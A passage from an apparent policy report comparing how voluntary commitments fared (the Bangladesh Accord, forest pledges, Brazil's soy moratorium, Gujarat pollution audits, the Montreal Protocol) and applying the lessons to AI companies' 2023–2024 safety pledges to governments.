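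Many of the original repairs also remain unfinished. In April 2026, thirteen years after Rana Plaza, the International Accord said that hundreds of factories in Bangladesh had yet to fix all their identified hazards. The programme does not reach every factory either. In October 2025, a fire in the Mirpur area of Dhaka killed at least 16 people behind locked exits. As far as the International Accord knew, the buildings did not supply its signatories.

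The Bangladesh Safety Agreement expires on 31 December 2026 unless the parties renew it. In April, brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a renewal. If the negotiations fail, the wider International Accord will continue, but the brands' specific obligations in Bangladesh will lapse while hundreds of factories still need repairs.

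## Forest pledges: the New York and Glasgow declarations and the soy moratorium

Groups of governments have promised three times since 2014 to end the loss of the world's forests by 2030, without accepting inspectors and arbitrators like the Bangladesh Accord's. Soy traders in Brazil made a narrower promise in 2006 not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. No court could enforce their promise either, but it reduced deforestation for years, until state tax laws made it expensive to keep.

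### What governments promised

The New York Declaration on Forests came out of a UN climate summit in September 2014. The United Nations' *Forests Action Statements and Action Plans* (2015) describes it as a "non-legally binding political declaration" with ten goals. The first goal was to at least halve the rate of natural forest loss by 2020 and "strive to end" it by 2030. Other goals were to help companies eliminate deforestation from the production of palm oil, soy, paper and beef by 2020, and to restore 150 million hectares of degraded land by 2020 and at least 200 million more by 2030.

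Anyone could sign the New York declaration, and by late 2015 it had 187 signatories: 38 national governments (counting the European Union), 20 states and provinces, 56 companies, 16 Indigenous organisations, and 57 campaign and research groups. The companies included Cargill, a large soy trader. Brazil's national government did not sign, but three of the country's Amazonian states did.

Brazil did endorse the Glasgow Leaders' Declaration on Forests and Land Use, issued at the COP26 climate conference in November 2021. Its signatories committed to work collectively to "halt and reverse forest loss and land degradation by 2030". The UK government's *COP26* (2021) page lists 145 endorsements by July 2022, from countries with more than 90 percent of the world's forests.

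The goal of halting deforestation by 2030 first entered a negotiated UN climate agreement in 2023, at COP28 in Dubai. The text only emphasises the importance of "enhanced efforts towards" that goal (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). Two years later 93 countries supported a "roadmap" for reaching it, but fell short of the consensus needed for a formal decision. Brazil published the roadmap on its own authority in November 2026, with no new commitments in it.

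### Forest loss against the goals

The first goal was to halve the loss of natural forest by 2020. Mongabay's *How do the U.N. forest declarations compare* (2021) calculates that the world missed this target by 63 to 75 percent, using primary forest loss as a proxy for natural forest loss.

For the 2030 goal, analysts draw a straight line down from the average loss in 2018–2020, which was 8.3 million hectares a year:

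allowed loss in year *t* = 8.3 × (1 − (*t* − 2020)/10) million hectares.

This gives about 4.2 million hectares for 2025. The actual figure was 7 million, according to the Forest Declaration Assessment 2026, as reported in allAfrica's *La déforestation recule, mais son éradication d'ici 2030 est hors de portée* (2026). That was 15 percent less than in 2024 but about 70 percent above the line. The excess since 2021 totals 10.7 million hectares, roughly the area of Iceland.

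To fall from 7 million hectares to zero by 2030, annual forest loss would have to shrink by 1.4 million hectares every year for five years. That is more than the 2025 drop of about 1.2 million hectares, which *Global deforestation falls 15 per cent, but world remains off track* (Nitnaware, 2026) describes as the sharpest since the baseline period.

Whether 2025 was better than the baseline at all depends on the definition of deforestation. The World Resources Institute's *Deforestation and Restoration Targets Tracker* uses satellite images to count forest that people have probably converted to farms, mines, roads or towns. This count is meant to exclude temporary losses, such as logged plantations that will grow back. By that measure, the loss in 2025 was 17 percent below the baseline. But the loss of humid tropical primary forest was 11 percent above it, and the loss of tree cover of all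 kinds was 3 percent above. The Assessment uses the same satellite data and definition as the Tracker, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Fires also make single years hard to interpret. The World Resources Institute's *Tropical Rainforest Loss Slowed in 2025, but Fire is a Growing Threat* reports that the tropics lost 4.3 million hectares of primary forest in 2025. This was 36 percent less than in 2024, when extreme fires had caused record losses, but 46 percent more than a decade earlier, soon after the New York Declaration was signed.

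The improvement in 2025 came mainly from Latin America, where deforestation was a third below the baseline. allAfrica attributes part of this to Brazil, which revived its action plan for the Amazon and strengthened monitoring. In the Congo Basin, where the Assessment found no comparable measures, forest loss remained high.

The Glasgow declaration probably contributed little to Brazil's progress. Brazil signed it under President Jair Bolsonaro, whose government drew wide criticism for weakening environmental protection. Deforestation fell after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva replaced him in 2023. Brazil had the same commitment under both presidents, so the change of government explains the fall better. Progress that depends on who governs is also easy to reverse. Peru's president, Keiko Fujimori, has promised faster approval for mining projects, which could threaten even protected areas in the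 Amazon.

### A shared duty that nobody in particular could break

Neither declaration gives any country a share of the task. The line for 2025 allows 4.2 million hectares of loss worldwide, but neither text sets how much of that may be in Peru or Indonesia. A government that lets its forests disappear can say it is doing its part, and no one can point to a limit it has exceeded. The New York text makes this easier because its signatories commit to "doing our part" in line with their "varying mandates, capabilities, and circumstances". This wording is much like that of the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, but no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol has followed the forest declarations.

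The governments also disagreed about what they had promised. Within days of the Glasgow announcement, Indonesia disputed that it had agreed to end deforestation. Hoppe and Scheewel (2026) report that an Indonesian official called the pledge "unfair", and that Indonesia aims instead for no net loss of forest. A country can meet that goal while still clearing natural forest if it plants enough trees elsewhere. The pledge to "halt and reverse forest loss" does not rule this out. Mongabay warned in 2021 that a country could replace natural forest with single-species plantations and claim success.

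Even if the declarations set clear national targets, nobody would be responsible for enforcing them. Neither declaration provides for complaints, rulings or penalties. Global Witness raised this problem on the day of the announcement in *COP26 Glasgow Leaders’ Declaration on Forests and Land Use* (2021), and blamed the same gap for the failure of earlier pledges. The Forest and Climate Leaders' Partnership, a group of governments, coordinates work on the Glasgow goals, but it has fewer members than the declaration has signatories.

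Only reputation is then left to hold a government to its word, and it works poorly when more than 140 governments share the blame for one global number. The number of signatories does not help either, since Downs and colleagues would expect many governments to sign a promise that requires so little of each.

### Money and measurement

The declarations did lead to some specific funding pledges, and the UK government's *World leaders summit on ‘Action on forests and land use’* lists those that accompanied the Glasgow declaration. Twelve donor countries pledged $12 billion of public money for 2021 to 2025, and private sources were to provide at least $7.2 billion. Donors also pledged at least $1.5 billion for the Congo Basin and $1.7 billion to support the land rights of Indigenous and local communities. More than 30 financial institutions said they would stop investing in activities linked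 to deforestation for farm commodities.

These pledges are easier to check than the forest goal because they name an amount, a period and a group of donors. But they are small for the task. Forest protection and restoration received about $6 billion in 2024, or 0.3 percent of the world's climate finance, according to Nitnaware. Only 29 percent of the major companies the Assessment examined had comprehensively committed to avoiding deforestation, although the New York Declaration had aimed to eliminate deforestation from the production of farm commodities by 2020.

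The pledges also produced a public record, because a coalition of civil society groups and researchers has measured progress every year since 2015, as the Forest Declaration Assessment's *Summary for Policymakers* (2025) explains. Governments cannot grade themselves, unlike the chemical companies in Responsible Care. The record makes failure visible, and campaigners can use it against their own governments. So far, though, it has mostly shown how far off the target is, and no particular government has to meet that target.

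### How the soy moratorium worked

The soy traders had a more immediate reason to act. In 2006 Greenpeace campaigned against companies whose meat came from animals fed Amazon soy, and McDonald's and other customers in Europe pressed their suppliers. The large traders in Brazil responded with a moratorium, which the government later endorsed.

The soy moratorium set a cut-off date of July 2006, later moved to July 2008 to match a change in Brazilian forest law. Traders agreed not to buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared after that date, even if the clearing was legal. To find such soy, analysts took the government's annual satellite maps of deforestation and checked newer images for soy growing on the cleared patches. They then compared these patches with farm boundaries in property registries to list the offending farms. The traders refused to buy from those farms, and auditors checked the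 traders' purchases.

Exclusion was a serious threat to growers because the signatories bought roughly 90 percent of the soy grown in the Amazon, so an excluded grower had few other buyers. The traders faced no fine for breaking the agreement, but they could lose European customers, and environmental groups sat with them on the working group that ran the scheme.

| | The two declarations | The soy moratorium |
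|---|---|---|
| Promise | End forest loss worldwide by 2030 | Buy no soy from Amazon land cleared after a fixed date |
| Complaints | Public criticism only | Environmental groups in the working group; customers |
| Measurement | Independent global estimates | Satellite checks matched to individual farms |
| Decisions | Nobody | The working group, then each trader's buyers |
| Cost | Not assigned to any country | Mostly growers' lost chance to plant on new land |
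| Penalty | None | Growers lost their main buyers; traders risked losing customers |
| Result | 7 million hectares lost in 2025, against a limit of 4.2 million | Less deforestation for soy, until the traders left in 2026 |

Gibbs and colleagues found in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (2015) that nearly 30 percent of new soy fields in the Amazon had replaced forest in the two years before the agreement, and that the share had fallen to about 1 percent by 2014. They also found that growers complied with the moratorium more often than with the law. In Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state, at least 627 soy farms had cleared forest illegally since the agreement began, but traders had excluded only 115 for breaking the moratorium.

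Under the moratorium's rules, traders checked only whether soy was growing on the cleared land, so a grower could clear forest for cattle and still sell soy from older fields. Some of the 627 farms may have done this. If so, the moratorium did more to protect soy's reputation than to protect the forest.

### How much forest it saved

The share of soy planted on former forest does not show how much forest the moratorium saved, because Brazil was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly in these years and soy prices were changing. In *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, Heilmayr and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these influences by simultaneously comparing deforestation before and after 2006, on land suitable and unsuitable for soy, and in the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, which the moratorium did not cover.

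Let D be the change in the deforestation rate after the agreement. The estimated effect is then

(D for soy land in the Amazon − D for other land in the Amazon) − (D for soy land in the Cerrado − D for other land in the Cerrado).

The first bracket removes policies that affected the whole Amazon equally, such as better policing. The second removes changes that affected soy land in both regions, such as a fall in the soy price. The remainder should be the effect of the moratorium, provided nothing else changed for soy land in the Amazon alone.

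The deforestation rate on soy land in the Amazon was 0.66 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, with a margin of 0.32 points either way. Over the first decade, this saved an estimated 1.8 million hectares (18,000 square kilometres), with a range of 0.9 to 2.7 million hectares. The central estimate corresponds to a reduction of about 35 percent. According to Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws*, a July 2026 study in *Science* gives the same percentage for the same decade, but the match is so close that it may not be an independent estimate.

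A weakness of the comparison is that growers who could not clear the Amazon may have moved to the Cerrado instead, raising deforestation in the comparison region. If so, the calculation counts forest as saved when the clearing only moved, and it overstates even the effect within the Amazon.

In *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation in Brazil*, Villoria and colleagues (2022) use an economic model to estimate that clearing displaced to elsewhere in Brazil offsets 43 to 50 percent of the reduction in deforestation from such policies. Applying that range to Heilmayr and colleagues' central figure would leave a net saving of around 9,000 to 10,000 square kilometres. Combining two models in this way is rough, but it suggests that the moratorium saved a substantial area even after displacement.

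Heilmayr and colleagues also conclude that the agreement depended on the state's satellite monitoring and property registries, which the traders did not have to build. A voluntary agreement in a country without these systems would have been much harder to check.

### The growers' objection and the competition case

The traders had made the promise, but much of the cost fell on growers, who had not agreed to it. Brazilian law lets farmers in the Amazon clear 20 percent of their land and requires them to preserve the rest. Under the moratorium, growers who cleared their 20 percent could not sell the resulting soy to most buyers. Growers also had much more influence over state legislatures in farming regions than European supermarkets did.

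They and their allies in Congress also objected on competition grounds. If companies that buy most of a crop jointly decide whom to buy from, they can leave some sellers without a buyer, which is the usual harm of a buyers' cartel. In August 2025 the investigative branch of CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case against about 30 companies and two trade associations on suspicion of such a cartel, and ordered them to suspend the moratorium while the case continued. CADE's tribunal later postponed that order until January 2026, and in November 2025 a Supreme Court justice, Flávio Dino, froze all proceedings about the moratorium.

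The traders could answer that they had not fixed prices or hidden their agreement, and that they were meeting their customers' demands. They had also worked with environmental groups and the government for years. But the objection was not frivolous, because exclusion was effective only when nearly all the large buyers acted together, and this joint action made the agreement look like a cartel. If each trader had decided separately, the legal risk would have been lower, but growers could have sold to the least strict trader, giving it cheaper or more plentiful supplies than its rivals.

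Antitrust law had also weakened enforcement under Responsible Care. Competitors who jointly restrain themselves may therefore need an explicit legal exemption, or a government that imposes the same rule on all of them. CADE never decided whether the moratorium was illegal. O Tempo's *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ended the case and the related lawsuits in August 2026.

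### State tax laws and the traders' exit

Several soy-producing states passed laws that withdrew tax benefits from companies with environmental standards stricter than the law required. Mato Grosso's took effect at the start of 2026, and the major traders withdrew from the moratorium that January. According to *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória* (Machado da Costa, 2026), tax incentives worth R$4.7 billion, about $900 million, were at stake.

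The tax laws are the more likely immediate cause of the traders' exit, because the proceedings at CADE were frozen at the time, though the threat of a cartel ruling must have made leaving more attractive. No contract penalised a trader for leaving, so reputation was the only reason to bear the cost of staying. Reputation had kept the traders in for nearly two decades, but the tax laws made staying more expensive, and leaving together probably did less damage to each company's reputation.

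The soy moratorium ended because people outside the agreement, who had borne its costs, persuaded legislators to penalise the companies that kept it. Its monitoring still worked and traders could still exclude growers, so it did not fail for the same reasons as the forest declarations. Better satellites would not have saved it, but a federal law protecting such agreements might have, as might giving a share of the benefits to growers who gave up their right to clear land.

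On 12 August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the state laws that penalize the soy moratorium (Petrov, *Brazil's Supreme Court Upholds State Laws That Penalize the Soy Moratorium*, 2026). It also ruled that the moratorium itself was constitutional (Brasil de Fato, *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*, 2026). Companies may therefore make such an agreement, and states may penalize them for it. Angela Barbarulo, Greenpeace Brazil's legal coordinator, saw an "apparent contradiction" between the two parts of the decision.

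The traders' association, ABIOVE, welcomed the ruling because it validated voluntary commitments, but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense. Mato Grosso's soy growers promised to fight any future agreement with similar restrictions.

The July study in *Science* estimates that the end of the moratorium could cause up to 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over the next decade. Spread evenly, that would be 140,000 hectares a year, or about 6 percent of the forest Latin America lost in 2025. The estimate is a forecast, and the improvement in the 2025 satellite data came before the traders left. The 2026 data will be the first to cover a year without them, but a sharp rise in forest loss could also reflect fires, soy prices or weaker law enforcement.

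## What the lasting commitments have in common, and what that predicts for AI

Three of the commitments described so far seem to have changed what people did: the mining ban at Los Cedros, the Bangladesh Accord and, until the large traders left it in January 2026, the soy moratorium. The Atrato ruling, the early version of Responsible Care and the forest declarations achieved much less. Constitutional rights to a healthy environment have mostly had small or uncertain effects.

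The table compares the commitments on seven features. Five correspond to the steps between a declaration and its effect: a duty specific enough to check, someone entitled and able to complain, measurement independent of the promisor, an outside decision-maker with a sanction, and enough money and capacity. The other two matter once a promise becomes burdensome: whether rivals have the same duty, and whether the promisor can rewrite the promise alone. After a court ruling, "promisor" means whoever has to carry out the order.

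| Feature | Los Cedros mining ban | Atrato ruling | Constitutional rights | Responsible Care before 2002 | Bangladesh Accord | Forest declarations | Soy moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific duty | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Able complainant | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Independent measurement | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
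| Outside decision and sanction | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Money and capacity | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rivals bound | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Promisor cannot amend alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Mining stopped | Mining spread | Often dormant | No clear cut in pollution | Most repairs done | Far off target | Worked, then ended |

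All three successes had a specific duty, independent measurement, and enough money and skill to keep the promise, although leaving Los Cedros required little of either. At Los Cedros and under the Accord, outsiders could also take a complaint to someone with the power to act on it. The soy traders answered only to their customers and to the environmental groups on their working group, and nothing stopped them from abandoning their commitment.

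Several failed commitments had some of the same features. Satellites measure forest loss independently, but no country has its own limit. The Atrato had three public watchdogs and a court order that no minister could repeal, but the agencies lacked money and control of the territory. Pennsylvania's environmental amendment survived for decades because it was hard to repeal, but for most of that time officials could safely ignore it.

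Seven commitments are too few to show which features matter. Seven features, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and chance alone can produce a neat pattern. If none of the features had any effect and each appeared at random in three of the seven commitments, the probability that at least one would appear in exactly the three that succeeded is 1 − (34/35)⁷, or about 18 percent. The ratings could also be biased, because anyone who knows that a promise was kept may be more likely to call its wording specific.

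Cost could explain the same results. The mining companies at Los Cedros gave up only the prospect of a mine, the Accord's fees were tiny compared with the value of what the brands bought, and growers bore most of the cost of the soy moratorium. At Yasuní, where complying was expensive, a clear mandate and a court deadline did not stop oil production.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence on independent measurement. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report it to the state regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, though an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably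 weren't taking all the readings they reported.

The regulator did little with the reports because it did not trust them. Manufacturers cited this neglect when they asked the court to abolish the audits. In 2010 the court refused and told the regulator to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives", as Harvard Kennedy School (2016) recounts in a teaching case.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years. Because the assignment was random, a selection effect is unlikely to explain the results.

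Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

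Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for particulate pollution, and put 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. Back-checks at these plants found that 59 percent exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, which suggests that the incentives made the difference, not the honesty of particular auditors. Some cheating continued. Auditors still placed 39 percent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

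Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28 percent. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, but capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

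Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. In the inequality C < p × S + R, honest audits raised p, the chance of detection, for every plant, but only the dirtiest plants faced a sanction S large enough to change what they did.

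The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. The trial also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state.

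### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have kept and tightened the Montreal Protocol for almost four decades. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, said in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The treaty has most of the seven features, and its trade rules address the problem of rivals in an unusual way.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from countries outside the treaty from 1990, and exports to those countries from 1993. A country that stayed out therefore could not profit by selling members the chemicals they had stopped making, and it could no longer buy CFCs from members. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer partners left to trade with. Members could exempt an outsider that met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it, so the ban was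 aimed at countries that kept polluting rather than at every country that refused to sign.

Poor countries faced a different problem, the cost of replacing equipment. Richer members pay into a Multilateral Fund that covers the extra cost of complying, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* calls "agreed incremental costs". If members cannot reach consensus on the fund, a decision needs a two-thirds vote, including majorities of both developing and other countries, so neither group can impose its terms on the other.

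Under the compliance procedure in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, one government can complain about another, the Secretariat can raise a problem, or a government can report itself. A committee of ten countries examines the case, though the countries involved take no part in its recommendations, and all the treaty's members then decide together what to do. Their options range from offering help or issuing a caution to suspending a country's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade and funding, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*. Governments still report themselves, as Israel did in 2025 after exceeding its limit for one group of chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*.

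Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, studied the first years of this committee. In 16 cases where governments had persistently failed to report data, the committee invited them to explain themselves. Four did not cooperate. The committee questioned the other 12, and half of them brought data to the meeting or sent it shortly beforehand. Victor found that the committee itself had influence only where complying was fairly easy. Money had more effect, and when the treaty bodies threatened to withdraw Mauritania's funding, they got almost immediate results. This supports Chayes and Chayes on the value of help, but also Downs and colleagues, because the help worked better when a government could lose it.

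Independent measurement is weaker, since governments report their own data. Scientists discovered a serious breach by sampling the air. After 2012 the global concentration of CFC-11, a banned chemical, began to fall more slowly, which suggested that emissions had risen. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* then used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 extra tonnes a year to eastern China in 2014–2017. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that emissions had returned to their earlier level by 2019. They suggest that early reporting and action by Chinese industry and government may have prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

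In 2016 members extended the treaty to HFCs, cooling chemicals that warm the climate. Almost all countries have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and world production and consumption peaked in 2023. But measurements of one of these gases, HFC-23, do not match what countries report. In November 2026 members encouraged one another to share data voluntarily but failed to agree on new monitoring stations or on stronger rules for reporting and illegal trade.

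They also agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. A technical panel had estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Secretariat calls the agreed sum adequate. The unspent money may mean that some countries cannot carry out projects fast enough.

Researchers still dispute how much credit the treaty deserves. Downs and colleagues' argument that it required little applies less well to the later phase-outs, which required far more than the first target. The trade bans and the fund also reinforced each other, so it is hard to tell how much each achieved.

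Climate promises show what can happen without such measures. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) recalls that a 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. By 2004, emissions had risen 32 percent. Barrett argues that an effective treaty must get countries to join, make them comply and require deep cuts, and that meeting only one or two of these conditions is easy.

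### Six predictions for voluntary AI commitments

If the same pressures act on AI companies and the governments that oversee them, their commitments should show six patterns.

1. Promisors keep cheap, checkable duties more often than costly ones. Publishing a safety policy costs little and anyone can see whether a company has done it, while delaying a profitable model is expensive. Barrett notes that compliance with the UN's 1992 climate convention was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet the Toronto target, and none did. Companies that delayed releases as reliably as they published documents would prove this prediction wrong.

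2. Promisors revise costly promises as they come near to binding, meaning near the point where the promise would force them to act. A promise to stop at a dangerous level of ability costs nothing until a model approaches that level. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, but gave up on its target when emissions were running about 30 percent too high. Some revisions correct real mistakes, however. The prediction concerns changes that ask less of the promisor and come shortly before the old wording would have restricted it.

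3. Promisors read unclear wording in their own favour. Indonesia, for example, took a pledge to halt forest loss to mean no net loss. A company that chose the stricter of two plausible readings, and gave up a release because of it, would be evidence against this.

4. Legal force narrows what is promised. The Toronto conference asked for a 20 percent cut worldwide, but Kyoto's binding limits required cuts averaging about 5 percent, and only from industrialised countries. The Accord likewise bound brands on fire and building safety, not on wages. The Montreal Protocol is a strong counterexample, because its binding limits grew tighter. That makes this the least certain of the six, and it may hold mainly where a law comes without funding or protection from rivals.

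5. Declarations without measurement leave little traceable change. They may still influence people, but nobody can show how much. Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because a federal database, separate from the code, recorded emissions.

6. Incidents and the threat of regulation raise compliance for a time. Bhopal led to Responsible Care, and Rana Plaza led to the Accord and to the Alliance, which closed after five years. A credible threat can be enough. In 2003, after a World Trade Organization ruling against American steel tariffs, the United States lifted them shortly before the European Union was due to retaliate. This prediction fails if companies do not tighten their conduct under pressure, or if they stay just as strict long after the pressure has gone.

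The first two predictions both follow from how much a company must give up to keep a promise, so a case that fits both should count as only one success. An example would be a company that publishes a safety policy on time and then weakens it just before the policy would delay a release.

These predictions also come after the events they have to explain. Anyone writing them in December 2026 already knows which AI companies have kept, changed or abandoned their promises since 2023, and can choose wording that fits. A match with the AI cases therefore shows that the predictions are consistent with what happened, but doesn't prove that anyone could have foreseen it. Promises that have not yet come due would be a fairer test.

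### Where the comparison may fail

King and Lenox could compare 3,606 chemical facilities, but few companies build frontier AI, so researchers cannot reliably separate the effect of a promise from the character of the company that made it. Having few companies might make cooperation easier, as it did for American nuclear operators. But one company that refuses to take part can put pressure on all the others, and joint restraint can raise the same competition concerns as the soy moratorium did.

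AI also changes faster than most of the institutions in these cases can act. A government accused under the Montreal Protocol's procedure had at least three months to reply, and the committee normally met twice a year. The first arbitration under the Accord took two years. An AI company can release several models in that time, so even a fair ruling may come too late to affect the model that caused the complaint. But promises about AI also come under strain sooner, so a few years may reveal what took decades to emerge in Pennsylvania.

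Measurement is probably the largest difference. In Gujarat, technicians could return to the same pipe or chimney within days and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. Dangerous abilities in an AI model have no standard unit like milligrams per cubic metre. If a test finds no dangerous ability, the model may lack it, or the testers may not have found how to draw it out. Assigning testers at random and paying them from a central pool would remove their reason to please the company, but they would still have to work out what to look for.

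AI companies also know more about their models than any regulator does. They see the results of training first and decide what outsiders may examine, so a company may realise that a threshold is close and rewrite its promise before anyone else knows the promise is about to apply. The chemical companies had a similar advantage, but their emissions left the factory, where others could measure them. An AI model that a company uses only internally may produce nothing that outsiders can measure.

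The comparison could also be too pessimistic. Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents, which hurt the companies themselves, than against routine pollution. If AI companies expect a disaster to hurt them too, they have a self-interested reason to take precautions, unlike a company whose pollution harms only a village downstream. That reason is weaker if they think a rival will cause the disaster anyway.

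## AI companies' pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

Leading AI companies have made three main sets of safety pledges to governments: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. All three are voluntary, cover frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and carry no penalty. The Seoul pledges are the only ones in which the companies promised to hold back a model that was too dangerous. By the summer of 2026, four of the leading companies had weakened or abandoned their own versions of that promise.

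### The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023 President Joe Biden called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July those four, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, signed eight commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies.

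The companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to look for dangers, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to reward outsiders who reported security flaws. They pledged to protect the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unreleased models, because anyone who steals them can run a copy. The other four commitments were to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

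Much of what the companies pledged is hard to violate. For example, the signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which is about as demanding as the chemical industry's promise of "ongoing reduction" in its waste. None of the eight commitments required a company to delay or withhold a model.

The scope was also narrow at first. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that stayed behind its rivals might never have built a covered model. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted at the time that the pledges were non-binding and applied only to future models.

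The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place. The government had never set up a way to check whether companies were keeping them.

### What the signatories disclosed

Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities tried to check from outside whether the companies had kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with wording taken from the commitments. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The researchers scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using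 only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53 percent, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers, all at 60 percent or more, were the members of the industry group Frontier Model Forum: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

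Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over 50 percent.

These scores measure disclosure, not compliance. A zero means the search found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish such evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. Secrecy is especially easy to justify for model weight security, since a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. A company with excellent security could score zero if its lawyers were cautious about disclosure. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that most companies could reveal more without harming their security or profits.

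Scores can also be too generous. A yes-or-no indicator gives mediocre but adequately documented red-teaming the same point as thorough red-teaming, and a company can raise its score by publishing more without changing anything else. Decoupling would therefore be hard to detect from these scores.

The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments because, unlike King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care, it has no comparison group of companies that did not sign. The search went back to the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for a safety measure from that spring, before any company had signed. Early signatories scored higher, but this could be a selection effect, since they were mostly large companies with safety teams and a habit of publishing research.

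The study's clearest finding may be that the public could learn little about well-known promises more than a year after most companies had made them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, reflect the company's role in the industry (some signatories mostly do not develop models), and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

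### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed in May 2024, were more specific. Each company that signed agreed to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on how a company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below these thresholds.

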